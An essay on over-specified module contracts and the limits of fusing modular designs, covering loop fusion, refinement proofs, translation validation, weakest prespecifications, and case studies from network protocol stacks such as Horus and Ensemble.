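# Over-specified interfaces and the limits of fusing modular designs

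## Modules, contracts and fusion

Engineers build most large systems out of modules, which are parts that people can build and check separately. Each module has a contract, a written specification of what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The alternative is integral design, in which the designers shape all the parts jointly and fix no contracts between them. Karl Ulrich made the same distinction between modular and integral architectures for manufactured products. Modular systems are easier to build and check, while integral ones tend to be faster or smaller. Fusion is an attempt to combine these advantages. People write separate modules, and a tool then merges their implementations into one program that can share or drop work at the boundaries.

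For example, suppose a weather station keeps a text file with one Fahrenheit temperature per line, and its users want the temperatures in Celsius. A small program converts them using three modules. The reader turns the file into a list of numbers, in the order of the lines. The checker replaces any impossible reading in that list, say one below −100 or above 150 degrees, with a marker that means "missing". The converter turns each number in the checker's list into Celsius and leaves the markers alone. The checker's contract could require it to take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length and in the same order, in which every entry is the original number or, if that number is out of range, the marker.

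The checker's list is an intermediate value, a result that one module passes to the next and that users of the whole system never see or ask for. The end-to-end requirement is what users need from the system, whatever happens inside the program. In this case, they need a Celsius figure for every plausible line of the file.

### What modules buy and what they cost

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) listed three benefits that programmers expected from modular programming: separate groups could write the modules with little communication, a programmer could change one module drastically without changing the others, and someone could study the system one module at a time. In the weather program, a new file format requires only a new reader module, and a tester can run the checker on made-up numbers without a weather station.

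Parnas also showed that the benefits depend on how a program is divided into modules. He divided a program that produces an alphabetical index in two ways. When each processing step was its own module, changing how the program stored its lines in memory required changing every module. The same change affected only one module when that module hid the storage format from the others.

The boundaries between modules make the weather program do extra work. The checker writes a full list to memory and the converter reads it all back, so the program passes over the data more often than necessary. It also repeats some work. The checker tests whether each reading is possible, and the converter then has to test each entry for the marker to recover that result.

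Safety margins also build up at the boundaries between modules. Suppose users need temperatures to within a tenth of a degree. The people who write the checker don't know how much error the converter will add, so to be safe they keep more digits than anyone needs. In physical equipment, the same caution produces oversized parts. Jones, Eckert and Gericke studied a hospital whose upgraded boilers had excess capacity, and traced the excess to design margins that people had probably added out of habit.

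Network engineers complained early on that modules made their software less efficient. In the Internet memo RFC 817, *Modularity and Efficiency in Protocol Implementation*, Clark (1982) called modularity "one of the chief villains" in the search for good performance. Network software is built in layers, each of which is a module. IP carries packets between machines, TCP turns the packets into a reliable stream of bytes, and applications such as Telnet, for remote login, run on top. Clark wrote that a firm boundary between two layers lets an engineer change one with confidence that the other will keep working, but that it also "almost inevitably leads to inefficient operation".

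The memo has timings from Multics, a mainframe operating system. Its TCP layer took about 3 milliseconds to handle an incoming packet of 576 bytes. One millisecond went on the checksum, a sum over the data that reveals damage in transit, and another 0.6 on copying the data twice. Computing a checksum means picking up every byte anyway, so Clark suggested doing it in the course of a copy, provided this didn't do too much harm to the program's modularity. (Multics was an unusually awkward machine for checksums, as Clark admitted, so the exact proportions are peculiar to it.)

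The memo describes another inefficiency that is harder to fix. When someone types a character in a remote login session, TCP on the server must acknowledge the packet, and a layer above must echo the character back to the screen. Most implementations sent several packets in reply when one would have been enough. To combine them, TCP has to wait a few milliseconds before acknowledging. Waiting suits remote login but not file transfer, where it delays the next packets. TCP therefore needs some information about the layer above it, which a strict boundary between the layers prevents it from getting.

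### Merging two loops

Fusion can remove the repeated passes. Here are the checker and the converter as separate loops:

```
for each x in readings:
    append check(x) to checked
for each y in checked:
    append convert(y) to celsius
```

The second loop uses each entry of `checked` exactly once, in the order in which the first loop produces it. Nothing forces the conversion to wait for the whole list, so it can move up into the first loop, right after the check. Now no part of the program reads `checked`, and the instruction that builds it can go. One loop remains:

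```
for each x in readings:
    y = check(x)
    append convert(y) to celsius
```

The value `y` still exists briefly in the processor, but the program never stores a list of such values. With a million readings, the separate loops read or write list entries four million times (read the readings, write the checked list, read it back, write the results), while the fused loop does so two million times. Once both steps are in the same loop, a compiler can also detect that an out-of-range reading leads directly to a marker and remove the converter's duplicate test.

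If another part of the program reads the `checked` list, perhaps to count the missing readings, then either the list has to stay or that part has to be fused too.

Compilers for neural networks apply the same step to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Absar, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Hexagon-MLIR*, define it formally for a compiler that targets Qualcomm's AI processors. A producer P computes a tensor Y from a tensor X, and a consumer Q computes Z from Y:

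- P: y := f(x)
- Q: z := g(y)
- fused: z := g(f(x))

In the weather program, f is the check and g is the conversion. The fused operation computes each y and uses it immediately, so it never writes the tensor Y back to memory. This is the simple case, in which each element of Z needs one element of Y. Absar and colleagues note that fusion in general must also handle transposed tensors and values that the program must compute more than once. They also complain that ready-made libraries of separate operations send data to main memory and back between calls, a problem Clark would have recognized.

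*Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on fusion in a type of neural network called a state-space model, defines two operations as fused only if the "intermediate tensor" between them never spills into slower memory. They can still count as fused if one finishes before the other starts, as long as the chip has room for the whole tensor. Fast attention kernels, the GPU programs at the core of language models, also depend on keeping intermediate values out of slow memory.

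Brahmakshatriya, Amarasinghe and Rinard (2026), in *Prophecy Variables, Program Analysis, Binding Times, and Staged Compilation*, used a code-generation system called BuildIt to measure how much time plain fusion saves on a pair of steps common in neural networks. The first step, a convolution, replaces each number in an array with a weighted sum of neighbouring numbers. The second, a ReLU, in its usual form sets the negative results to zero. Fusing them replaces two passes over the array with one. On an array of 1,024,000 numbers with a three-number filter, fusion cut the time from 2,594 to 2,341 microseconds. Across all the sizes tested, the fused version ran 1.04 to 1.11 times faster.

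That gain required no change to any contract. The final array is the same, and nobody had asked for the intermediate array. BuildIt also fuses only when every operation that might directly follow the convolution is a ReLU with the same threshold, so no path through the program needs the unmodified result. The gain is modest, though, and was measured only for one-dimensional convolutions on a single Intel processor. With a nine-number filter, which requires more arithmetic per pass over the data, the speedup never exceeded 1.07. This kind of fusion reduces memory traffic, so it helps little when a program spends most of its time on arithmetic.

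### What makes a transformation verified

A tool that merges modules can introduce errors that may be very hard to spot in the merged program. A verified transformation guards against this with a proof, or a check on each run, that the output program refines the input program. Refinement means replacing a specification or program with one that allows only behaviours the original allowed.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement for LLVM, a widely used compiler infrastructure. Wherever the original function returns a well-defined value, the new function must return the same value. It may behave differently only on inputs for which the language leaves the original's behaviour undefined. Where there is no undefined behaviour, refinement is the same as equivalence.

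Whether a fused program refines the original depends on what counts as behaviour. In CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, a program's behaviour is whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, along with its sequence of externally visible events, such as reading input or printing. Knothe and Bringmann (2026) explain in *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* that the sequence leaves out internal operations because otherwise the compiler could not reorder anything. By this standard the fused weather program refines the original, since the disappearance of `checked` is invisible from outside.

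But suppose the checker prints a warning for each impossible reading and the converter prints each result. The original program prints all the warnings first, while the fused one mixes warnings with results. The proof fails because the order of the visible output has changed, even if no user cares about that order.

A developer can get this assurance by proving once that the tool transforms every program correctly, or by leaving the tool unproved and having a checker examine each result and reject the bad ones. The second approach is called translation validation or credible compilation. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had an AI coding agent build the same three compiler optimisations both ways. For the removal of unreachable code, the version with a check on each run took 18 minutes of the agent's active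 time, while the fully proved version took almost six hours and 4,348 new lines of theorem statements and proof. Overall, the full proofs took roughly ten times the effort, or about four times if one also counts the work on the shared checker. However, checking adds time to every run, and the check took longer than the optimisation itself.

AI is also making the checks easier to produce. Liao and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes proofs and counterexamples, and the small trusted core of the proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects them, so nobody has to trust the language model. On 148 LLVM transformations, the system proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

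### Reading one design and running another

Parnas described something like this in 1972. Programmers would write separate modules, a tool would assemble them in whatever way ran fastest, and "the separation between modules may not be clear in the final code". The computer would therefore have to keep several representations of the program, with another program to map between them.

This arrangement is attractive to auditors, the outside reviewers who check that a design meets its contracts and that the contracts rule out the hazards that matter. With verified fusion, they could read the modular specification while the machine ran an integral implementation, and a proof would link the implementation to the specification.

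The need is growing because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing a piece of AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, no one inspected the generated code line by line. The project relied on a review of the specification, a proof that the system conserves money, and checks while the program ran. The approach mostly worked, but the AI sometimes silently dropped parts of specifications longer than a few pages, so a specification has to be kept short or split into pieces.

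Some designs can't be understood by inspecting them. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes three components for photonic chips, which carry data as light. Researchers specified what each component should do to the light and what shapes a factory could make, and an algorithm worked backward to a structure, often one that "no human would have drawn". The resulting components are up to 500 times smaller than earlier ones. Hardly anyone could judge such a part by looking at its shape, even though anyone can follow the statement of what it is for.

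Rinard argues that formal specifications and checked components remove the need for human code audits. That may be true of the code, but someone still has to decide whether the contracts rule out the right hazards, and no proof of refinement can settle that.

The arrangement is also worth much less if the fused program is much slower than one designed as a whole. Suppose the weather station's users want only the average temperature, to within a tenth of a degree, and a fourth module averages the converter's list. Someone designing the whole program would average the Fahrenheit readings and convert only the result, which takes one conversion instead of a million. This works because converting the average gives the same result as averaging the converted readings.

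The shortcut slightly changes how the computer rounds intermediate results, however, so the last digits of the answer change. If the contracts require those digits exactly, contract-preserving fusion cannot use the shortcut, because the fused result must still behave as the modules' contracts together allow. Such a contract is over-specified, meaning that it forbids behaviour the end-to-end requirement would accept. The remedy is renegotiation, which means changing the contract to allow more behaviour while still meeting the end-to-end requirement.

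We don't yet know how much of the gain from integral design survives when people write modules and a verified tool fuses them, or how loose the contracts can be while a reviewer can still tell whether a design meets them.

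## The claim stated exactly, and how to test it

The claim is that contract-preserving fusion falls short of integral design mainly because the modules' contracts are over-specified. Testing this requires an exact description of what a pair of contracts allows and what users need. A simple way is to treat each as a relation, which is a set of pairs of an input and an output acceptable for that input.

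### Contracts as relations

Suppose one module turns an input x into an intermediate value y, and a second module turns y into an output z. Contract A is the set of all pairs (x, y) for which the first module may return y when it receives x. Contract B is the set of all pairs (y, z) for which the second module may return z when it receives y. If an input appears in several pairs, the implementer can choose which of the paired outputs to return. The checker's contract in the weather program allows no choice, because each list of readings has exactly one correct checked list. A contract to return any one of the day's 24 readings would pair the list with up to 24 outputs.

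Together, the two contracts allow these pairs of input and final output:

```
A;B = all pairs (x, z) such that, for some y,
      (x, y) is in A and (y, z) is in B
```

The end-to-end requirement R is also a set of pairs (x, z). It contains every output z that would satisfy the users when the input is x. The modular design is sound if

```
A;B ⊆ R
```

which means that users would accept every output the contracts allow. Two further conditions keep the modules from getting stuck. Each contract must offer at least one output for every input it covers, and B must cover every y that A allows.

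In these terms, the contracts are over-specified whenever A;B is strictly smaller than R, which is usually the case.

This test is only as good as the written version of R. Suppose the weather station's staff look through the checked list for signs of a broken thermometer, but R mentions only Celsius figures. The contracts then look stricter than necessary, and a designer who trusts R may remove something the staff use.

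### What a fused program has to preserve

Depending on who relies on what, a tool that merges the two modules has to preserve one of these:

1. The intermediate value itself. The fused program must still produce a y, with (x, y) in A and (y, z) in B, because someone logs it or inspects it. Call this value-preserving fusion.
2. Only the behaviour of A;B. The program must return a z that the two contracts together allow, and it need not produce any y. This is contract-preserving fusion.
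3. Only R. The program may return any z that users would accept, whatever the contracts say. Call this requirement-preserving fusion.

The lowest achievable resource use, whether measured in running time, energy or chip area, can only fall or stay the same as one moves down this list. Deleting the instructions that output y from the most efficient program that preserves the intermediate value leaves a program that still satisfies A;B and uses no more resources. The most efficient contract-preserving program therefore uses no more than the most efficient program that preserves the intermediate value. It also satisfies R, because A;B ⊆ R, so the most efficient requirement-preserving program uses no more than it does.

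```
cheapest value-preserving
    ≥ cheapest contract-preserving
    ≥ cheapest requirement-preserving
```

This result is about the best possible programs. A real tool may do worse with more freedom, since it has more programs to search.

If auditors check a running system by comparing its intermediate values with contract A, the program has to keep producing those values and loses the speed it would gain by dropping them. An auditor who wants both the speed and the assurance has to rely on a proof that the fused program satisfies A;B.

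### Sorting a list to find its middle

Suppose contract A is "sort the list" and contract B is "return the middle element". A pairs each list with the same numbers in ascending order, and B pairs each odd-length list with its middle element. A;B therefore pairs each odd-length list with its median. If users want the median, A;B and R are the same relation.

No user sees the sorted list, so a fused program doesn't have to produce it. It can instead use selection, which picks an element at random, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, and continues only with the group that must contain the median.

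The median of the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5 is the third smallest number. If the program picks 4, it finds one smaller number (2) and three larger ones (7, 9 and 5). Since 2 and 4 are the two smallest, the median is the smallest of the other three. If the program then picks 5, it finds that 7 and 9 are both larger, and it can stop without comparing 7 with 9.

The saving grows with the length of the list, because selection time grows in proportion to the length and sorting time grows faster. For about a million numbers in random order, sorting by comparing pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons on average, while selection takes about 3.4 million.

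The contract "sort the list" requires a complete ordering that nobody needs, but this requirement applies only to the intermediate value and doesn't restrict the final output. Contract-preserving fusion can already ignore it without changing any contract, even though "sort the list" looks like a typical case of over-specification.

However, a compiler that merges loops would not replace sorting and taking the middle with a selection algorithm. Someone has to supply that algorithm and prove that it always gives the same answer. Otherwise, the fused program stays slow even though its contracts allow a fast one, so a slow fused program is not, by itself, evidence of an over-specified contract.

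### Rounding before adding

Suppose contract A requires the first module to round each of 1,000 readings to the nearest 0.01, and contract B requires the second module to add the rounded numbers. Users need a total within 5 of the true one. Rounding changes a reading by at most 0.005, so 1,000 roundings change the total by at most 5, and the design is sound.

Adding the unrounded readings would take less computation, because it skips 1,000 roundings, and would be more accurate. (This assumes exact addition and ignores the small errors of floating-point arithmetic.) But it would violate the contracts. If every reading is 0.004, the true total is 4, and users would accept anything from −1 to 9. The contracts, however, require the first module to round each reading to 0.00 and the second to return 0, so a program that returns the correct total does not meet them.

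Contract-preserving fusion can merge the two loops and avoid storing the rounded list. It still has to round each reading before adding it, because the rounding affects the final output.

Renegotiating contract A solves the problem. The contract could instead require the first module to return, for each reading, any number within 0.005 of it. The total is still within 5, so users are as well protected as before. The old rounding module meets the new contract, and so does a module that returns the readings unchanged, so a fused program can leave out the rounding. Contract A could be looser still, since a large error in one reading does no harm if the others are accurate enough. The loosest version that works with a given B and R is called the weakest prespecification.

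### The argument, premise by premise

With these definitions, the argument for the claim has four premises:

1. The contracts forbid some behaviour that users would accept.
2. Some program that behaves in this forbidden way costs less than every program that keeps to the contracts.
3. Contract-preserving fusion cannot produce that program.
4. This accounts for most of the difference in cost between fused and integral designs.

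One example is enough to show that contracts forbid acceptable behaviour, such as a total of 4 for a thousand readings of 0.004. Most real contracts probably forbid something users would accept, so satisfying this premise proves little.

It is harder to show that the forbidden behaviour is faster. Users in the rounding example would also accept a total of 7, but no program gets faster by aiming for 7. A designer has to produce a faster program and compare it with the best program that keeps to the contracts, which may be much faster than the one in use. Comparing it only with the program in use would make the sorting example count as evidence, since selection is much faster than sorting.

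By definition, contract-preserving fusion cannot produce the more efficient program, because the result of such fusion must stay within A;B and that program's behaviour lies outside it. No experiment could support or refute this premise.

Whether the contracts account for most of the difference in performance needs to be tested, because a fused program can be slower than an integral design for other reasons. The tool may miss an optimisation that the contracts allow, as in the sorting example. The integral design's builders may have spent longer tuning it for one machine. They may also have persuaded the users to accept less, in which case the two designs no longer meet the same R.

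This last premise also holds by definition if we consider only the best possible programs. Let c be the lowest resource use of any program that keeps to the contracts, and r the lowest of any program that meets R. Ideal fusion uses c and an ideal integral design uses r. The contracts explain the whole difference, because c and r differ only in whether the program must keep to them.

The claim becomes informative only when it concerns real tools and real designs. If a tool's fused program costs t and an actual integral design costs d, then

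```
t − d = (t − c) + (c − r) − (d − r)
```

The difference t − c is the improvement the tool missed, c − r is the loss caused by the contracts, and d − r is the improvement the integral designers missed. The claim is that c − r makes up most of t − d. Nobody knows c or r for a program of realistic size, so engineers have to estimate the contracts' share of t − d by experiment.

### Four measurements

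One such experiment is to build four versions of the same system and measure them. Suppose the costs are as follows:

| Version | Modules | Contracts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfused | separate | original | 100 |
| Fused only | merged | original | 70 |
| Loosened only | separate | loosened | 90 |
| Fused and loosened | merged | loosened | 40 |

Fusion and renegotiation (loosening the contracts) together save 60. If the engineers fuse first, fusion saves 30 (from 100 to 70) and renegotiation saves another 30 (from 70 to 40). If they renegotiate first, renegotiation saves only 10 (from 100 to 90) and fusion then saves 50 (from 90 to 40). The saving attributed to renegotiation is therefore 10 or 30, depending on which step comes first, even though the four programs are the same.

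The results of the two orders differ by 20, which is the part of the saving that requires both changes. The weather program's shortcut is a saving of this kind, because the program can average before converting only if the contract is looser and the modules are fused. The looser contract alone saves nothing, because as long as the converter and the averager are separate modules, the converter still has to deliver a million Celsius figures. Fusion alone removes some passes over memory but leaves the million conversions in place.

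The savings from fusion and renegotiation can also overlap. In the rounding example, let each read, write, rounding and addition count as one unit of work. The separate modules use five units per reading (read, round, write, read again, add), or 5,000 in total. The fused version uses 3,000. Under the looser contract, the first module can pass on the list it received, so even the unfused version needs only 2,000, and fusion then saves nothing more. Renegotiation therefore saves 3,000 units if it comes before fusion, but only 1,000 if it comes after.

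The claim concerns what contract-preserving fusion cannot reach, so the more relevant figure is the 30 saved by loosening the contract after fusion. Averaging the two orders would instead credit renegotiation with 20 of the 60 in the table.

Even this figure can't show whether the contracts account for most of the gap to integral design, because none of the four versions was designed as a whole. Showing that requires a fifth program, built to meet the same R by people who had no module contracts to follow. If it measures 35, the gap between it and the fused-only version is 35, and looser contracts close 30 of that. If it measures 10, the gap is 60, and looser contracts close half. Using the fused-and-loosened version as the integral design would be circular, because the contracts would then account for the entire gap by construction.

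A fair comparison also requires running all versions on the same machine with the same inputs and a similar amount of tuning, and checking that the loosened versions still meet R. The loosened versions must also use their new freedom. A compiler normally preserves what a program does and has no information about what its contract would allow, so loosening the contract has no effect if the program still rounds every reading.

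If the fused-only and fused-and-loosened versions still use the same amount of resources after all this, the contracts the engineers loosened were not what limited that tool.

### Ensemble and the Protocol Accelerator

Two group communication systems from Cornell University illustrate the difference between preserving the contracts and preserving only the requirement. In group communication, programs on several machines form a group and exchange messages with guarantees about delivery. *The Horus and Ensemble Projects Accomplishments and Limitations*, by Birman, Constable and colleagues, describes how Horus, written in C, and its successor Ensemble, written in OCaml, build these guarantees from stacks of small modules.

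Each module, or layer, does one job, such as encrypting messages or numbering them so that a receiver can ask for lost ones. A layer can add a header to an outgoing message, and the matching layer on the receiving machine reads it. A message may pass through 20 or 30 layers that do nothing to it. A layer that needs to send one bit may have to add a header large enough for an integer.

Liu, Kreitz and colleagues (1999), in *Building Reliable, High-Performance Systems from Components*, used a theorem prover called Nuprl to generate faster versions of Ensemble's stacks. Kreitz explains the method in *Building Reliable, High-Performance Networks with the Nuprl Proof Development System*. A developer describes the common case for a layer, such as sending an ordinary message to one other machine. Nuprl then simplifies the layer's code by assuming that case. This often reduces 250 to 500 lines to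 one update of the layer's records and one event for the next layer. Nuprl also proves that the short version is equal to the long one whenever the assumption holds.

Further theorems describe what happens when an event passes from one layer to the next, so the tool can join the short versions into a single path through the whole stack. The result has this form:

```
if common_case(event) then fast_path(event)
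else original_stack(event)
```

Every unusual event still goes through the original code, so the new program matches the old one in all cases. Given the names of the layers, the tool generates the code and proves it correct in less than 30 seconds. Kreitz, citing experiments by Liu and colleagues, reports that the new code outperformed the best earlier version of Ensemble by a factor of 3 to 5 in applications with ten or more layers.

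This proof is stricter than contract-preserving fusion requires. If a layer's contract allowed two answers and its code always returned the first, the fast path would have to return the first too. The fast path also reproduces any bugs in the original, because the proof does not depend on the original stack being correct.

The Protocol Accelerator, which van Renesse presented in *Masking the Overhead of Protocol Layering* in 1996, went further and changed the message format. In the original Horus, each layer padded its header to a multiple of four bytes. The accelerator packs the header fields of all the layers together, ignoring layer boundaries. It normally sends the fields that never change during a connection, which take up about 76 bytes in Horus, only with the first message. Later messages identify the connection by a 62-bit random number.

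The accelerator also saves time without changing the format. It predicts most of the next header and sends each message before the layers update their records. Outgoing messages usually bypass the layers.

With four layers written in OCaml, a round trip between two workstations took about 170 microseconds, compared with about 1,500 for the original C version of Horus. The 170-microsecond time holds only up to about 1,650 round trips per second, because the postponed work must still be done. At the maximum rate of about 1,900 round trips per second, with a memory clean-up after each one, the average rose to about 400 microseconds.

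A machine without the accelerator can't read the repacked messages, because it can only read the old headers. The applications at each end still get the messages they need. If R covers only those applications, repacking is requirement-preserving fusion that breaks a contract fixing the header format. If users also need to communicate with existing machines, the old format is part of R and repacking is unacceptable. Van Renesse points out that this problem would arise with TCP/IP.

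Ensemble is not a pure example of contract preservation either, because its optimiser also compresses headers. It adds one function to compress them on sending and another to expand them on receipt, and proves the fast path equal to the stack with these functions included. In one three-layer example, compression reduces the layers' combined header to little more than a sequence number.

This compression broke no contract because Ensemble fixes no byte-level format for its headers, as *Distributed communication in ML* (Hayden, 2000) explains. Members of a group only have to use the same format, so the bytes on the network are an intermediate value between the sender's stack and the receiver's. The same compression would violate TCP's contract, which fixes the header format. Whether an optimisation requires renegotiating the contract can therefore depend on how much the original designers specified.

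The published latencies for the two systems are hard to compare. This table separates the time that the software adds to a one-way message from the time on the network, in microseconds:

| System | Software | Network | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horus in C | 345 | 355 | Hayden |
| Ensemble | 240 | 355 | Hayden |
| Ensemble with 1997 optimisations | 41 | not stated | Hayden |
| Protocol Accelerator | 50 | 35 | van Renesse |

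The theorem prover did not generate the 1997 optimisations, which also compressed the usual headers to 8 bytes. The Protocol Accelerator ran on a much faster network and with a small stack, while the default Ensemble stack has about 20 layers. Birman and colleagues say that the theorem prover produced speedups comparable to those van Renesse had achieved by hand, and that the manual approach had introduced bugs. These results do not isolate the benefit of changing the header format.

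Isolating the effect of the header change would require the fused-only version in the test above, which keeps the Protocol Accelerator's other techniques but restores the old headers. Van Renesse expected such a version to improve latency significantly but did not measure it.

The network figures give a rough lower bound on the time the old headers would have added. The bare network took 75 microseconds for a round trip with messages of up to 40 bytes, and at least twice as long with larger ones. The 76 bytes of unchanging fields would push every message over that limit, adding at least 75 microseconds and raising the round trip from 170 to at least 245. Those 75 microseconds are only about 6 percent of the 1,330 by which the accelerator beat the original Horus, but they would have made the accelerator at least 44 percent slower.

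## How loose a module's contract can be

The rounding example ended with a contract that allowed any number within 0.005 of each reading, but a looser contract would also have been safe. When B and R are fixed, a short calculation gives the exact limit on how far the engineers can loosen A.

### Fixing one module

Hoare and He (1985), in *The Weakest Prespecification*, defined this limit for any two relations B and R. Call it W:

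```
W = all pairs (x, y) such that every z
    that B allows for y is acceptable for x under R
```

In other words, A may pass on y if the users would accept anything that B could then do with it. The proof that this is the right limit rewrites one statement several times:

```
A;B ⊆ R
⇔ for all x, y, z: if (x, y) is in A and (y, z) is in B,
                   then (x, z) is in R
⇔ for all x, y: if (x, y) is in A, then every z
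                with (y, z) in B has (x, z) in R
⇔ for all x, y: if (x, y) is in A, then (x, y) is in W
⇔ A ⊆ W
```

The first step uses the definition of A;B. The next regroups the conditions, which is possible because "(x, y) is in A" doesn't involve z. So a contract for A is safe with this B exactly when it lies within W, which makes W the loosest safe contract.

An exercise and solution on the University of Toronto's *weakest prespecification, weakest postspecification* page leads to a practical way of finding W. For a given x, the method takes the outputs that R forbids, traces them back through B to every y that could produce one, and allows only the remaining values of y.

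Suppose B halves an integer and rounds down, and R requires the original integer x back. For x = 5, B returns 5 only when given 10 or 11. W therefore allows A to return either 2x or 2x + 1, though a designer would almost certainly have specified 2x. In binary, the two answers differ only in the last digit, so a circuit for A could leave that digit at whatever value was on the wire.

As with the sorted list, loosening the contract doesn't help a tool that merges the two modules. A;B already equals R under the strict contract, so a fused program can just return x.

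In the rounding example, W lets A return any list whose total is within 5 of the true total, including the original list. Hoare and He proved that B meets R by itself exactly when W lets A return its input unchanged.

This definition can allow a crash when B's contract lists no output for some y. Suppose B returns 100 divided by y, and its contract lists no output for y = 0. Then no z can be unacceptable, so W allows A to return 0 for every x, and the program crashes. The simplest fix is to also require that B cover y. Hoare and He instead added a fictitious final state for programs that never finish, and treated a program that might not finish as one that might do anything. W then excludes any y on which B could hang, unless R accepts every outcome for that x. They also showed that engineers can avoid the fictitious state by writing each specification in two parts: what must be true at the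 start, and what the program guarantees if it is.

For some inputs, W may allow no y at all. If B doubles an integer and R requires the final output to equal the original input x, A has no valid integer to return when x is odd. No contract for A will work, so the designers have to change B or R.

Many modules also have memory, so their behaviour is a sequence of signals rather than a single answer. Finding the missing part of such a system is called the unknown-component problem, and Villa (2015) surveyed the research on it in *Component-Based Design by Solving Language Equations*. The loosest answer takes the same form as W. In *Sequential Synthesis by Language Equation Solving*, Yevtushenko, Villa and colleagues (2003) exclude every sequence that could combine with the known part to produce a forbidden result. They used the method to design a converter between two mismatched communication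 protocols. The trap reappears here as a component that gets stuck because it has no response to some input, and they gave an algorithm for the loosest solution that can always continue.

### Loosening both modules at once

Loosening B's contract tightens W, the loosest contract for A. Suppose B may round up or down when it halves. Given 11, it may now return 6, so 2x + 1 is no longer safe for x = 5. Only 10 gives 5 whichever way B rounds, so W now requires exactly 2x. The designer who wrote 2x may have had a good reason, since that contract leaves B's builders free to choose how to round.

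There are now two sound pairs of contracts:

| Contract for A | Contract for B |
|---|---|
| Return 2x or 2x + 1 | Halve, rounding down |
| Return 2x | Halve, rounding either way |

Taking the looser entry from each column would be unsound, because A could return 11 for x = 5 and B could round it up to 6. So there is no single loosest pair of contracts, and someone has to decide which module gets the freedom. (If A must return 2x, B can have more freedom still. It can return anything at all for an odd number, because it will never receive one.)

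Chen and Sanders (2000) pointed out in *The weakest specifunction* that the earlier methods could find only one missing component at a time. They instead looked for the loosest function that turns an existing component into a complete design. They worked out this function for two missing components, one running in parallel with the existing component and the other running after both, and used it to derive a distributed program for greatest common divisors.

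A shared time limit shows how much freedom independent contracts remove. Suppose two modules may take at most one second in total, and let x and y be their times in seconds. The allowed pairs satisfy x + y ≤ 1 with x, y ≥ 0, and form a triangle with an area of 1/2.

Independent contracts limit x and y separately, say x ≤ a and y ≤ b. Both modules may use their full allowance, so a + b can be at most 1. The pairs that the contracts allow form a rectangle with area ab. This is largest when a and b are both 1/2, which gives 1/4, or half the area of the triangle. Ranges with gaps don't help, because the longest times allowed for the two modules must still add up to at most 1.

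With n modules, the allowed region has a volume of 1/n!. The limits must again add up to at most 1, and their product is largest when each is 1/n, so the contracts cover at most 1/nⁿ. The best possible share is therefore n!/nⁿ:

| Modules | Largest share that independent limits can cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

The same sum arises in physical products, where the tolerances of stacked parts add up.

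### When the lost freedom costs something

These percentages need not be a problem, because users need only one good design and a small region can contain the best one. If the designers know that the best division of the second is 0.7 and 0.3, they can set the limits there. The resulting rectangle covers only 42 percent of the triangle but still contains the best design.

The loss appears when the best division depends on something the designers learn after fixing the limits. Suppose one of two modules will be hard to build and the other easy, and each is equally likely to be the hard one. A full second of allowance would save $10 on the hard module or $1 on the easy one, and a shorter allowance saves proportionally less. Engineers who can wait until they know which module is hard give it the whole second and save $10. Fixing the limits in advance at half a second each saves $5 + $0.50 =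 $5.50. Any other division fixed in advance also saves $5.50 on average.

A fusion tool can recover this loss if users see only the total time. Two contracts of half a second each together allow any total up to one second, which is all that R requires, so the merged program can divide that second in any way. The fixed limits mainly burden people who build the modules separately.

But fusion can't help when both choices appear in the output. Suppose one module of the weather program writes the temperatures and another writes the heading that gives the unit. Users will accept either Celsius or Fahrenheit, as long as the heading matches the figures. Contracts that don't refer to each other have to fix the unit in advance. If they fix Celsius and the thermometers report Fahrenheit, the program has to convert a million readings, and contract-preserving fusion can't remove that work. Someone designing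 the whole program would avoid it by using whichever unit the thermometers report.

Neither contract can be loosened alone, because a heading module that could name either unit might print "Fahrenheit" above Celsius figures. Together the two contracts are still over-specified, since they forbid output that users would accept. Allowing that output would require the modules to choose a unit jointly, which no pair of independent contracts can express. This limits the claim that fusion falls short because of demands nobody needs, since each demand may be necessary given the other even though the pair is not.

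### Contracts that refer to each other

Richer contracts can recover these gains, but they make the modules somewhat less independent. The simplest remedy for the weather program is a setting that both modules read. One contract then requires its module to write the figures in the chosen unit, and the other requires its module to name that unit. People can still build and test the modules separately, but each has to support both units. The designers also have to foresee which choices the setting should offer.

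A contract can also make one module's time limit depend on how much time the other takes. The first module may take any time x up to one second, and the second may take up to 1 − x. This allows every pair of times in the triangle. In the cost example, the first team uses the full second if its module is the hard one and otherwise leaves it all to the second team, so the saving is always $10.

However, the second team now has to wait for the first and work within whatever time is left. If its module can't run in less than 0.2 seconds, the first team's limit has to fall to 0.8 seconds. The contract also lets the first team use the whole second, and if it always does, the average saving drops back to $5.50.

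The two modules could instead share a single contract, x + y ≤ 1. This also recovers the whole triangle, but checking either module against it requires knowing the other's time. A small change to one module can make the pair violate the contract.

Grouping the modules is a compromise. For four modules sharing a second, separate limits cover at most 9.4 percent of the allowed region. Giving each of two pairs half a second to divide between its modules covers 37.5 percent. Each team then has to negotiate with one other team instead of three.

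### Ranges in vehicle design

Car makers face this problem because many teams design parts that affect how a car behaves in a crash. *Computing solution spaces for robust design* (Zimmermann and von Hoessle, 2013) presents an algorithm that gives each design parameter its own range. Any combination of values from these ranges should meet the crash requirements, so the teams can work independently. The ranges form a box with one dimension per parameter, and the algorithm searches for a large box. Engineers can also tell from a narrow range that the design is sensitive to that parameter.

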